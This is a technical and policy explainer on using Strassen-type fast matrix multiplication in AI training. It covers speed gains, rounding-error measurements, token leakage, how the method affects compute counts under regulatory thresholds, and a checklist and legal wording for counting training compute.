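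*FMM-class GEMM kernels for NVIDIA tensor cores*, an unsigned page advertising software of this kind, reports similar results. Its tests on Nvidia's H100 generation of chips found gains of 9% to 14% on matrices from large models, but only where the wider dimension exceeded roughly 25,000. For narrower layers, the software uses the standard library. The page is weak evidence about ordinary training because it is marketing and mostly covers operations used in compressing models and in certain unusual optimisers.

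Mixture-of-experts models are even less suitable. If a chip has 16,384 tokens to process and a layer sends each token to eight of its 128 experts, the average expert receives 1,024 tokens, far below the 6,500 an H100 needs. Developers can gather tokens from many chips to give each expert more, but the experts' matrices are often narrow too. This may be why FalconGEMM used fast schemes least often for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model.

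Attention gains nothing from one level of Strassen's method on any chip in the table. It compares tokens by lists of 128 numbers, so K is 128, and 4/128 is more than twice the limit even for an H20. Attention would therefore stay at the schoolbook count, which matters most for runs with long contexts.

Faster matrix multiplication does not shorten the other work in a training step, such as exchanging data between chips and updating the weights. If multiplications by large weight matrices took 70% of a step and became 5% faster, the whole step would take only 3.3% less time.

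A developer who claims a large saving should therefore be able to list the shapes of the matrix products on each chip, once the model is fully divided, and say which products used a fast scheme. An outsider who knows the chip can check this list against the inequality in a few minutes. A run on H20s could plausibly use one or two levels for most of its weight products. A developer who claims that Strassen's method saved time on most layers of a mixture-of-experts model on H100s would need strong evidence.

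### Use in real training runs

Two searches of research preprints in early December 2026 found no report of a Strassen-type algorithm being used in large-scale pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The searches did not cover news reports, and leading developers publish little about the low-level software they train with, so a run may have used one without outsiders knowing.

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote that production-level deep learning does not use these algorithms, which they attributed to a lack of efficient programs. The one system they mention that was built for training, the 2025 program StraGCN, trains graph networks, which learn from networks of linked items and are usually tiny compared with a large language model. Their own program and Jangda's were tested on inference.

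Inference will probably use these algorithms before training does, because the weights stay fixed and a mistake does not ruin months of training. Xie and colleagues have run one level of Strassen's method inside SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. On H20s, their version processed 1.2% to 5.6% more text per second than SGLang's usual FP8 version. Training could follow if chips with a lower F/β become common (Rubin may be one in BF16), or if developers find that rounding errors do little harm.

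A compute threshold gives developers a reason to use a fast method even where it saves no time. A developer with H100s might accept a slower run to perform up to an eighth fewer operations, if the regulator counts the operations actually performed. For a run 2% over the threshold, training on 2% less data would be a much easier way to get under it. The slower method becomes more attractive for a run 10% over, where the alternative is a noticeably weaker model or the duties that come with crossing the threshold.

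## Judging whether the cheaper products train an equivalent model

Using a Strassen-type algorithm to get under a threshold benefits a developer only if the resulting model is about as good as one trained with the schoolbook method. The two models would be identical in exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, and Strassen-type algorithms usually produce larger rounding errors.

The relation that Kaplan and colleagues found between compute and loss gives a rough standard for whether a model trained with fast multiplication is about as good as one trained with the schoolbook method. One level of Strassen's method saves at most an eighth of the operations. A developer could save the same eighth with the schoolbook method by training a slightly smaller model on slightly less data. By that relation, the loss would rise by about 0.7%, which is 0.013 nats per token for a language model with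 a loss of 2 nats per token. If the rounding errors from one level add more than this to the final loss, shrinking the run would have given the developer a better model. For two levels the limit is about 0.027 nats per token.

### How sums of blocks lose precision

A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of digits. Rounding to BF16 changes a number by up to 0.4%, and rounding to the most common FP8 format changes it by up to about 6%.

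Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits after every operation. Let A have rows (2, 1.23) and (3, 1000), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the product is simply A. The schoolbook method gets every entry right. Strassen's formulas give:

| Entry | Correct value | Strassen with three digits |
|---|---|---|
| top left | 2 | −2 |
| top right | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| bottom left | 3 | 0 |
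| bottom right | 1000 | 999 |

The top left entry is M1 + M4 − M5 + M7, which should be 2004 − 1000 − 3.23 − 998.77 = 2. But M1 starts from 2 + 1000, which rounds to 1000, so M1 comes out as 2000. M7 starts from 1.23 − 1000, which rounds to −999. The large numbers then cancel, but the rounding errors they caused remain.

The largest error here is 4, which is small compared with the 1000 in A but twice the size of the entry it affects. This is typical of Strassen-type algorithms. Classical theory gives a limit on their error relative to the largest entries of the two matrices, but no useful limit for a small entry. The schoolbook method has a stronger guarantee, because the error in each entry depends only on the row and column that produced it. Each further level of recursion in a Strassen-type algorithm adds sums that already contain rounding errors, which loosens the limit.

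The form of an algorithm with the fewest operations need not be the most accurate. *Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm* (Dai and Lim, 2022) compares two forms of Strassen's algorithm by their growth factors, which measure how much an algorithm can enlarge errors. Strassen's original form has a smaller growth factor than the Winograd variant, which needs fewer additions, and was also more accurate in the paper's experiments.

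Several changes reduce the error without adding block products. A program can multiply rows by powers of two so that they have similar magnitudes before it adds them, then undo the scaling at the end. It can also flip the signs of some block rows and columns in a way that cancels out in the result. In *Randomization of Approximate Bilinear Computation for Matrix Multiplication* (2019), Malik and Becker proposed choosing these signs at random. A third option is to rewrite the algorithm in another basis, which changes its coefficients but not its rank.

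### Predicting the error from the coefficients

In their September 2026 study of FP8, Xie and colleagues worked out how far a change of basis can help. They use a measure called Φ. For each block product, they add up the squares of its coefficients in each of the tables U, V and W, then multiply the three sums. Φ is the total over all products.

In Strassen's original form, M1 multiplies a sum of two blocks of A by a sum of two blocks of B and is used in two blocks of the result, so it contributes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to Φ. Each of the other six products contributes 4, so Φ is 32. The schoolbook method has eight products that contribute 1 each, so its Φ is 8.

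The reason for the squares is that rounding a sum causes an error proportional to the size of the sum. If the entries are independent and average zero, the expected square of a sum grows with the squares of its coefficients. The multiplication passes the error on, and decoding copies it into every block that uses the product. With s as the typical relative rounding error of an encoded number, this gives

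(relative error of the result)² ≈ 2s²·Φ/(mkn)

For a 2×2 grid, the predicted error is therefore √(Φ/8) times that of the schoolbook method. Each further level at which a method is applied multiplies the error by the same factor.

| Form | Φ | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most accurate form with seven products | 200/9 ≈ 22.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.63 |
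| Strassen (1969) | 32 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Winograd variant | 56 | 2.65 | 7 | 18.5 |

No exact method with seven real-valued block products can have a Φ below 200/9, so the predicted error is always at least 5/3 of the schoolbook's. The proof starts from de Groote's 1978 theorem that all such methods are Strassen's method in different bases. Xie and colleagues then show that Φ is convex along the paths connecting these bases, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic had already found the form that reaches this minimum and called it "probably optimal" by a related measure. Some of its coefficients are fractions such as 1/√3, so it needs scalings and extra additions, but these hardly affect the operation count for large matrices.

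Doubling the error has about the same effect as dropping one binary digit from every number. BF16 keeps four more binary digits than FP8. If the formula also holds for BF16, which the study did not test, four levels of Strassen's original form in BF16 would have about the same error as the schoolbook method in FP8. Developers already train large models in FP8, so one or two levels in BF16 seem likely to be tolerable, though adding a level to FP8 training is riskier.

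AlphaTensor's schemes do not offer a better tradeoff between error and multiplications saved. Xie and colleagues tested twenty of them on random matrices in emulated FP8 arithmetic. ⟨3,4,5;47⟩ had 3.65 times the schoolbook error, or 2.88 times after they chose a better basis. For ⟨4,4,5;63⟩ the figures were 4.43 and 3.05. Both schemes save a little under 22% of the multiplications, while two levels of the most accurate seven-product form save 23.4% with a predicted error of 2.78 times the schoolbook error.

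### Tests on trained models

The study also tested the predictions on 2,352 matrix products from the layers of five language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using a real FP8 program on H20 chips. The average relative error, depending on the model, was 2.8% to 4.8% for Strassen's original form and 2.5% to 4.1% for the most accurate form. The most accurate form had a lower error than the original on 98.4% of the products and typically reduced the error by 14.8%, close to the 16.7% predicted from Φ.

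Small errors in each layer can add up across a model, so Xie and colleagues also measured the loss of two whole models on 32 consecutive passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how much one level in FP8 raised the loss compared with the same model without FP8 rounding.

| Model | Strassen (1969) | Most accurate form | Passages on which the second was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.108 nats | 0.049 nats | 30 of 32 |
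| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.135 nats | 0.122 nats | 22 of 32 |

An extra 0.108 nats lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 10% on average. All four figures are well above the limit of 0.013 nats for one level, but they overstate the harm from Strassen's method because they include the effect of rounding to FP8. That rounding raises the loss even with the schoolbook method, by an amount the study does not report. The Llama difference is also of borderline significance, and a test on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks was too small to detect a difference in accuracy.

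Xie and colleagues did include the schoolbook method in FP8 in their companion paper, *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on 240 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy. The next subsection explains the last column of the table.

| Multiplication method | OpenBookQA correct | ARC-Easy correct | OpenBookQA answers changed by later text |
|---|---|---|---|
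| Schoolbook, BF16 | 34.6% | 84.2% | 0% |
| Schoolbook, FP8 | 33.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Strassen, one level, FP8, repaired | 35.4% | 82.5% | 7.1% |
| Most accurate form, two levels, FP8, repaired | 32.9% | 80.8% | 7.9% |
| FalconGEMM, one level, FP8 (two versions) | 31.7–32.9% | 78.3–80.0% | 4.6–7.5% |
| Strassen, two levels, FP8, unrepaired | 18.8% | 39.6% | 37.9% |

The repaired versions scale each token's numbers by a power of two before adding them, and round the sums of weights together so that their rounding errors partly cancel. Two levels of recursion in FP8 ruin the model without these repairs. The repairs bring its accuracy close to that of schoolbook multiplication, although 240 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

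Φ alone is not enough to determine whether a program is safe. Two-level Strassen has 512 versions that differ only in their signs and all have the same Φ. Xie and colleagues ran all of them in FP8, without the repairs, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The best version had 1.37 times the perplexity of the BF16 model, the version with Strassen's original signs had 63 times, and the worst had 1,056 times. A reviewer therefore needs test results for the exact program a developer used, including its signs and rounding rules.

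### Later text can affect earlier predictions

A language model should predict each token only from the text before it. Attention enforces this with a mask that hides later tokens. Ordinary multiplication by a weight matrix also keeps tokens separate, because each row of the result depends on only one row of the input. Strassen's method adds the rows of different tokens together and relies on cancellation to separate them again.

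The three-digit example shows how this can fail. Let the rows of A be two tokens in order, and let B be the weights. Replacing the later token's 1000 with 5 changes the top left entry from −2 to the correct value of 2, even though that entry belongs to the earlier token.

Xie and colleagues tested for this by replacing only the text that the model was not supposed to use. When they replaced it with unrelated filler, 4.6% to 7.9% of OpenBookQA answers changed in the repaired and FalconGEMM versions, and none changed in the schoolbook versions. The problem also occurs between users whose requests a chip processes together. Changing one request changed the answer to the other on 39.6% to 51.8% of 164 questions.

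Any method that saves multiplications has to mix tokens in this way, since the paper proves that an algorithm in which no product carries later rows into earlier results needs all mkn block products. Xie and colleagues solve the problem by using integers to make the cancellation exact. A signed 8-bit integer can go up to 127. One level of Strassen's method adds at most two numbers, so if none exceeds 63 in magnitude, every sum fits without rounding. Two levels add at most four numbers, so the limit is 31. The result then matches schoolbook multiplication of the same integers bit for bit.

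For such a program, a reviewer can check the number ranges instead of comparing the two methods' accuracy. However, smaller integers represent the model's numbers less precisely. With a limit of 31, three of the four models tested had a higher loss than with schoolbook FP8. With a limit of 63 and two further techniques to reduce rounding error, all four did at least as well as with schoolbook FP8.

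### Evidence from training

These tests all used finished models, and the same errors could have different effects during training. The weights might adapt to them, or errors in the gradients might build up over many steps and make the run unstable.

Ballard, Weissenberger and Zhang (2021), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training using Arbitrary Precision Approximating Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, did train networks with fast algorithms, but theirs give only approximate results even in exact arithmetic. One of them, by Bini, uses 10 products instead of 12 to multiply a 3×2 grid by a 2×2 grid. It computes the top left entry as

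A11·B11 + A12·B21 − λ·A12·B11

where the last term is an error that shrinks with λ. The algorithm also divides by λ, so a very small λ enlarges the rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best compromise leaves a relative error of about 0.035%, compared with about 0.00001% for the schoolbook method. The other approximate algorithms in the study have theoretical errors of about 0.5% to 10%.

Ballard and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in a multi-layer perceptron, a simple type of neural network. This is encouraging because Bini's error is smaller than the rounding error of a single BF16 number. But the network was small, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a large language model would remain stable over months of low-precision training.

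Experiments with 4-bit training show how sensitive a larger model can be to scaling and rounding. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports runs of 30,000 steps with 8-billion-parameter models, none of which used fast multiplication. Three of the 4-bit runs, with different scaling and rounding settings, ended with losses of 2.290, 2.316 and 2.324. That spread of 0.034 is more than twice the increase in loss that would be acceptable from one level of Strassen's method, although some of it may be chance because each combination of settings was run only once. Another run, with fewer safeguards against rounding errors, had repeated spikes in its loss.

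The leak between tokens could also make a model's training loss look better than its real ability. The training text contains the tokens that the model is learning to predict, and if information about them reaches earlier positions, the model could learn to use it. A developer could reduce this risk by arranging each batch so that the algorithm only adds together tokens from different documents. To check the result, a reviewer should measure the loss with schoolbook multiplication, or have the model predict text that it has not yet received.

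The three products in training probably differ in how well they tolerate a fast method, but none of these studies tests them separately. Only the forward product, X·W, can leak information about later tokens into a prediction. The product for the weight changes, Xᵀ·G, already sums contributions from all the tokens, so mixing them does no harm in itself, although errors there still enter the weights. A cautious developer might use a fast method only in the backward pass, where one level of it would save about 8% of the weight products' total operations.

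The most convincing evidence would be pairs of training runs with the same model, data and random seed, where one run uses schoolbook multiplication and the other uses the fast program. A developer could do this with small models of several sizes to see whether the gap in loss grows with size. Repeating the schoolbook run with other seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance, which matters when the limit is only 0.013 nats.

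### Layers that learn their own multiplication

Some researchers replace the matrix product with an operation that takes less computation and that the model learns during training. In *StrassenNets* (2017), Tschannen, Khanna and Anandkumar had a network learn the coefficients in U, V and W. They first tested it on 100,000 pairs of random 2×2 matrices, and after about 25 random starts it rediscovered an exact method with seven multiplications.

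*Changing Base Without Losing Pace* (Ailon, Bercovich and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for modern chips called Strassen-Tile. It cuts the inputs and weights into 4×4 tiles and uses learned coefficients to turn each tile's 16 numbers into r numbers. It then multiplies matching numbers, adds up the results and converts them back into 4×4 tiles. Multiplying two tiles takes r multiplications instead of 64, so r = 24 saves about 62% for large matrices. Two levels of Strassen's method give an exact result with r = 49. With smaller r, the layer generally computes something other than a matrix product.

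Ailon and colleagues trained two image classifiers from scratch, with different results. The smaller one, with 4.3 million parameters, had an accuracy of 71.5% with ordinary layers, 69.5% with r = 16, 72.0% with r = 24 and 75.8% with r = 49. The larger one, with 21.5 million parameters, fell from 80.9% with ordinary layers to between 77.2% and 78.2%. Its accuracy dropped even with r = 49, where the layers could in principle have learned exact multiplication, so the drop probably came from the difficulty of training them.

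They also trained TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, after replacing 66 of its layers. With r = 24, it matched the ordinary version after about 280 billion tokens and then outperformed it. A full training run would take around 3 trillion tokens, so the final ranking is unknown. Each tile mixes four neighbouring tokens, so the researchers scored only every fourth prediction, and the model could not generate text in the usual way.

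A Strassen-Tile model has no schoolbook version with the same outputs. The ordinary TinyLlama is a different model with different parameters, so its operation count is not the nominal count of the modified one. Strassen-Tile mainly computes r ordinary products of smaller matrices, and the nominal count is the number of operations those products take by the schoolbook method, plus the operations for the conversions. A regulator who uses the nominal count would therefore recognize the full reduction in operations, as for any other more efficient model design.

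The formula 6PD would overstate the compute of these layers about fourfold, so a developer has to count their operations from the design. With r = 24, a layer stores 24 learned numbers for every 16 weights in an ordinary layer, so P rises by half while the main operations fall to three eighths of the ordinary number. Each stored number takes part in one multiplication for every four tokens instead of one for every token.

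## Counting a whole training run that uses fast multiplication

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula 6PD gives 6 × 2×10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25 operations, 20% above the EU's threshold. Assume that 90% of these operations are in matrix products that can use a Strassen-type algorithm, and the other 10% are in products too small or too narrow for one. This count leaves out attention for now.

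### From the nominal count to the performed count

Let c be the share of the nominal operations that use the fast scheme, and s the fraction of them that the scheme saves. Then

performed count = nominal count × (1 − c·s)

For large matrices, s is 1/8 with one level of Strassen's method and 15/64 with two.

| | Schoolbook | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that can use the fast scheme | 1.08×10^25 | 9.45×10^24 | 8.27×10^24 |
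| Other products | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 |
| Performed count | 1.2×10^25 | 1.07×10^25 | 9.47×10^24 |

One level would leave the run above the EU's threshold, at 1.05×10^25 operations, even if every product used it. Two levels bring the performed count below the threshold if at least 71% of the operations use them.

The example assumes two levels of fast multiplication because that puts the two counts on opposite sides of the threshold. No published training run has used two levels, and on H100s even one level is often slower than standard multiplication.

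In the two-level case, the performed count is only 5.3×10^23 operations below the threshold. Any of the following would use up that room:

- Attention, if the model has GPT-3's width of 12,288 and trains on contexts of about 3,260 tokens. The length doubles if the program skips the comparisons with later tokens.
- Fine-tuning on about 440 billion further tokens by the schoolbook method.
- Generating about 1.3 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with a model of the same size.

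A developer who applies the saving to 6PD and makes no other adjustment could therefore report a run as below the threshold when the full count of operations performed is above it.

### Two answers from one hardware formula

The developer could also count the operations in the same two-level run from its chip usage. Suppose it uses H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, and each chip actually performs 40% of that, or about 396 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 9.47×10^24 operations take 2.39×10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.65 million chip-hours. Ten thousand H100s would finish in just under 28 days.

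For this run, the EU's hardware formula multiplies the number of chips, the time and the peak speed per chip to get 2.37×10^25 floating-point operations, the number the chips could have performed at full speed. It then multiplies by the utilisation, 40%, to get 9.47×10^24, the number they performed.

The developer would probably log a different utilisation. The easiest speed to record is tokens per second, about 418 per chip here. At 6P, or 1.2×10^12 operations per token, each chip appears to run at 501 trillion FLOP/s, or 50.7% of its peak. With this utilisation, the formula gives the nominal count of 1.2×10^25.

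So the same chips, hours and formula put the run above or below the threshold depending on which utilisation is used. Both utilisations are correct, but one uses the operations performed and the other uses the nominal operations, each divided by the peak. Their ratio is therefore always the ratio of the two counts, which is 1.27 for this run.

Developers and reviewers also use utilisation figures that they have not measured on the run. The European Commission assumed 50% for a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train, using the same peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models when no better figure is available. The table applies these and other values to the 6.65 million chip-hours.

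| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Epoch AI's default for large language models | 7.1×10^24 |
| 40% | operations performed | 9.5×10^24 |
| 50% | the Commission's assumption | 1.18×10^25 |
| 51% | 6PD, divided by time and peak speed | 1.2×10^25 |
| about 100% | share of time in which the chips were busy | 2.4×10^25 |

Any utilisation above 42.2% puts this run over the threshold. A count from the hardware formula therefore means little unless the developer explains the source of the utilisation figure.

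Epoch AI recommends estimating compute from both the architecture and the hardware, then comparing the results as a check. The check can't reveal a wrong number of parameters or tokens if the developer derived the utilisation from 6PD, because the two results will then agree anyway. Even with independent figures, a gap is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's two estimates for a few models differed by up to a factor of 1.7, so a gap of 1.27 could easily come from ordinary estimation error. A schoolbook run with a utilisation of 50.7% would also take exactly as many chip-hours as the two-level run.

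### Why reported speeds can exceed a chip's peak

People who write matrix multiplication programs nearly always report nominal speeds, as in the Cray supercomputer test described earlier. Zhu and colleagues do so to compare fast and schoolbook programs fairly. Dividing the schoolbook count by each program's time ranks the programs by how quickly they finish.

The earlier estimate for an H20 shows why this is useful. One level of Strassen's method would shorten a 16,384×16,384 product from 59.4 to 52.9 milliseconds:

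- By nominal operations, the Strassen program runs at 166 trillion FLOP/s, 12% above the chip's peak.
- By performed operations, it runs at 146 trillion FLOP/s, 2% below the peak.

The second figure would make the Strassen program look slightly slower than the schoolbook one, although it finishes 11% sooner.

The convention also keeps a program from looking efficient because it does unnecessary work. *maxDNN* (2015) presents a program for convolutions, the main operation in many image models. Nvidia's profiler at the time apparently calculated efficiency from the number of floating-point instructions that a chip executed, so a wasteful program could score well. The paper instead counts only the operations that the direct method needs. A fast algorithm therefore gets credit for operations that it never performs.

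If the speed is above the peak, either the figure is nominal or someone used the wrong peak. The figure can still be nominal when the speed is below the peak. One level of Strassen's method can raise the nominal speed of a product to at most 114% of the peak, and two levels to at most 131%. In a whole training run, chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other, so nominal utilisation will usually stay far below 100%. The 51% in the worked example would look normal in any technical report.

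### What profilers and hardware counters record

A developer might try to measure the operations directly instead of choosing a utilisation figure. The available tools fall into two groups that measure different things.

Most software profilers hook into the model's code, read the dimensions of each matrix product and calculate how many operations the schoolbook method would need. flops-profiler's *Source code for flops_profiler.profiler* therefore calls its output "estimated" operations, and the estimate covers only the forward pass. Epoch AI warns that low-level optimisations can make the true number differ from these estimates.

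The count this kind of profiler records for a Strassen-type program depends on how the programmer wrote it. If the model's code requests an ordinary matrix product and a library carries it out with the fast algorithm, the profiler uses only the original dimensions and records the nominal count. If the model's code contains the smaller block products explicitly, the profiler adds them up and gets close to the performed count. If the program is a custom operation that the profiler does not recognise, it may record nothing for that operation.

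Hardware counters record the instructions that the chip executes, so they measure the performed count more directly, but they also include recomputation and any padding. If the two-level run repeated its whole forward pass to save memory, using the fast scheme there too, the chips would perform 8/6 as many operations, or 1.26×10^25. That is within about 5% of the nominal count, so a reviewer who compared the raw reading with 6PD might conclude that the run had used the schoolbook method throughout. The EU's guidelines exclude recomputation, and subtracting it brings the figure back to 9.47×10^24.

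| Tool | Reading for the two-level run |
|---|---|
| Software profiler, fast scheme hidden in a library | 1.2×10^25 |
| The same, with a multiplication and its addition counted as one | 6×10^24 |
| Software profiler, block products visible | 9.5×10^24 |
| Software profiler, fast scheme not recognised | 1.2×10^24 |
| Hardware counters, no recomputation | 9.5×10^24 |
| Hardware counters, whole forward pass repeated | 1.26×10^25 |

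The software readings depend on the profiler handling the backward pass correctly, which it often doesn't. Hobbhahn's *How to measure FLOP for Neural Networks empirically?* compared several tools on 13 image classifiers running on an Nvidia P100. The forward pass was easy to count, and most of the tools agreed on it. The one tool that also covered the backward pass recorded zero for some operations and counted others repeatedly, including a single operation that it counted 16 times in one network.

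These faults in the tool had nothing to do with fast algorithms, but they can distort a count more than a fast algorithm would. If a profiler missed one of the three matrix products in each layer's training step, the count would be a third too low, compared with a fifth for the two-level scheme. Hobbhahn found the faults partly by changing the batch size. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many operations as a single image, but for some networks the profiler recorded a different ratio. A reviewer can repeat this test in minutes. A developer can also profile only the forward pass and multiply by three, since the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

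The developer also needs to check the counters. A counter that covers only a chip's general-purpose units leaves out nearly all the matrix multiplication on a modern AI chip, because the tensor cores do it. A single tensor-core instruction performs thousands of operations, so the developer must convert instructions into operations correctly.

### A fast algorithm that is already in routine use

Convolutions provide a real case in which the performed count fell far below the nominal one. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Neighbouring positions share most of their pixels, and a method based on Shmuel Winograd's work uses this overlap to save multiplications. (It is a different algorithm from both the 15-addition variant of Strassen's method and Winograd's 1968 trick.)

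Take one row of four pixels, d0 to d3, and three weights, g0 to g2. The layer needs two sums:

- y1 = d0·g0 + d1·g1 + d2·g2
- y2 = d1·g0 + d2·g1 + d3·g2

The direct method takes six multiplications. Lavin and Gray (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a form that takes four:

- m1 = (d0 − d2)·g0
- m2 = (d1 + d2)·(g0 + g1 + g2)/2
- m3 = (d2 − d1)·(g0 − g1 + g2)/2
- m4 = (d1 − d3)·g2

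Then y1 = m1 + m2 + m3 and y2 = m2 − m3 − m4. With pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and weights 2, 4, 6, the products m1 to m4 are −4, 30, 2 and −12. This gives y1 = 28 and y2 = 40, the same as the direct method. The program can calculate the combinations of weights once and reuse them across the image.

Applying the same idea in both directions produces a 2×2 patch of outputs with 16 multiplications instead of 36, a 2.25-fold reduction. A version for 4×4 patches needs 36 instead of 144, a fourfold reduction, but loses more precision. The method also works for computing both gradients in the backward pass. As with Strassen's algorithm, the extra additions matter little in large layers. By Lavin and Gray's formula, they add less than 2% to the work of a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels.

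Lavin and Gray also considered Strassen's method but found it less attractive than fast convolution. Each level of Strassen's method reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 8/7 and halves all three dimensions of the matrix product, while fast convolution reduces it by a factor of at least 2.25 and shrinks only the largest dimension.

Standard libraries adopted fast convolution, so developers got it without having to turn it on. According to *RepVGG* (2021), which proposes a network built from 3×3 convolutions, Nvidia's cuDNN and Intel's MKL enable it by default. On an Nvidia 1080 Ti, 3×3 convolutions ran about four times as fast as other sizes, with speed calculated from the number of operations direct convolution would need. The standard version of the fast algorithm would explain a factor of 2.25, and the rest presumably came from better-tuned programs or larger patches.

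A developer may not know which algorithm ran. *perf4sight* (2021), which predicts the time and memory needed to train convolutional networks, explains that cuDNN chooses among three algorithms for each layer by proprietary rules. The researchers could not predict the choice, so they included the operation counts of all three in their predictive model. If Nvidia's libraries began to choose Strassen-type schemes for large matrix products in the same way, developers of language models would also struggle to determine the performed count, though they could still calculate the nominal count from the model's design.

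Fast convolution could in principle bring an image generator's operation count below the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. If a training run had a nominal count of 2×10^23 operations, all in 3×3 convolutions, the chips would perform about 9×10^22 using the standard version of fast convolution. Real image generators also contain other layers, so the reduction would be smaller.

### The gap and the 30% margin

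The European Commission measures its 30% margin from the figure that the provider reports, so the percentage gap between the two counts depends on which one the provider chose to report. The table gives both percentages.

| Case | Nominal count above performed | Performed count below nominal |
|---|---|---|
| One level, 90% of operations | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| Two levels, 90% of operations | 26.7% | 21.1% |
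| Two levels, all operations | 30.6% | 23.4% |
| Three levels, 90% of operations | 42.3% | 29.7% |
| Three levels, all operations | 49.3% | 33.0% |

For the worked run with two levels, the gap between the performed and nominal counts fits inside the margin whichever count is correct. But the margin has to cover all errors together, so a developer who reports the performed count has almost no room for other errors if the nominal count is correct. A reported count of 9.47×10^24 allows a true count of up to 1.23×10^25, which is only 2.6% above the nominal count, and attention alone could add more than that.

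With two levels, a developer who reports the performed count falls outside the margin only if the fast scheme covers more than about 98.5% of the operations. A developer who reports the nominal count stays within the margin in every case in the table except the last.

### Which runs the choice can affect

The choice of count changes whether a run is over the threshold only if the run's nominal count exceeds the threshold by no more than the percentage in the middle column of the table. With two levels on 90% of the operations, for example, the choice matters for nominal counts from 10^25 to 1.27×10^25 under the EU's threshold and from 10^26 to 1.27×10^26 under California's.

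For a model with 200 billion parameters, the nominal count reaches the 10^25 threshold after 8.33 trillion tokens. The performed count reaches it after 9.39 trillion tokens with one level and 10.56 trillion with two. In this example, a training run on 8 trillion tokens is below the threshold and one on 11 trillion is above it by all three counts.

If training runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, about 5% would be in the range for one level and 10% in the range for two. The true share could be higher, because developers have a reason to plan runs that end close to a threshold.

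The gain in capability is also modest. If the threshold applied to operations performed instead of nominal operations, a developer using two levels of fast multiplication could use about 27% more nominal compute before reaching it. Under the relation between compute and loss that Kaplan and colleagues found, this would lower the loss by about 1.2%.

### Checklist for preparing or reviewing a count

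The European Commission can now fine providers, so a developer near the EU's threshold will probably have to defend its figure. The same steps apply to the other thresholds, but each law has its own list of what to include in the count.

1. Calculate the nominal count from the model's design. Use 6PD for the weight products of a dense model, and add attention, fine-tuning and whatever else the rule covers.
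2. If the result is clearly below the threshold, stop, because a fast algorithm can only lower it. If it is more than 1.5 times the threshold, three levels of Strassen's method or fewer cannot bring the run below the line.
3. For a run in between, find out which multiplication algorithms the software used, including any that a library selected automatically.
4. Group the matrix products by shape. For each group, record its share of the nominal operations, the scheme and the number of levels. Treat any product without a record as schoolbook.
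5. Calculate the performed count from these groups, and include the extra additions if the matrices are small.
6. Next to every utilisation figure, write down which operations it counts, the peak speed and the number format. Reject a figure that only measures how long the chips were busy.
7. For a software profiler, check that it counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, covers the backward pass and recognises custom operations. Double the batch size and see whether the count doubles.
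8. For hardware counters, check that they cover the tensor cores, then subtract recomputation if the rule excludes it.
9. Report both counts, each with its own margin of error, and keep the logs and software versions behind them.

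## Wording and checking a threshold so that the algorithm does not matter

If a developer reports both counts, the regulator still has to decide which one applies. Legislators can settle this in the wording of the threshold. They have a precedent, because the people who rank supercomputers had to deal with Strassen's method long ago.

### The Linpack rule

The TOP500 list ranks computers by the Linpack benchmark, in which a machine solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken. TOP500 fixes the number of operations at 2/3·n³ plus smaller terms, and the program must use an algorithm that performs that many. This rules out Strassen's method, which would need fewer operations for the matrix products inside the calculation.

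The reason, according to Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*, is that Strassen's method would "distort the true execution rate". For example, IBM's Blue Gene/L, the top machine of 2005 and 2006, ran the benchmark at 280,600 billion FLOP/s, about 76% of its theoretical peak of 367,001 billion. If it had done all the work with two levels of Strassen's method at the same real speed, it would have finished in 49/64 of the time. The benchmark's fixed operation count would then have given it a score of about 366,500 billion, almost exactly its peak, even though the gain came from the algorithm and not the hardware.

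For an older form of the benchmark, with 1,000 equations, Netlib's *LINPACK Benchmark Ax=b* allows any optimised code but uses a nominal count of its operations, as if the code had used standard Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations. HPC Challenge, a wider set of benchmarks, bans Strassen's method from its Linpack test because the method changes the operation count. It allows other substitute algorithms if the entrant discloses them and a committee approves.

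The 1,000-equation rule is a better template for a law than the TOP500 rule, because a regulator wants to know how much training a model has had and has no reason to ban a program that saves chip time. TOP500 has to exclude programs that skip operations because it measures how fast a machine performs them.

### Charging every product at the schoolbook count

A legislator could define the nominal count like this:

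> "Training compute" means the number of additions and multiplications that training would take if every product of an m×k matrix and a k×n matrix took 2mkn operations, whatever algorithm, number format or hardware the developer uses. A product assembled from smaller products counts once, at its full size.

Without the second sentence, a developer could write the seven block products of Strassen's method into the model's code and call each one a separate matrix product. Counting each one as 2mkn operations would give the performed count again. The definition should also cover approximate products, or a developer could avoid it by using a slightly inexact algorithm such as Bini's.

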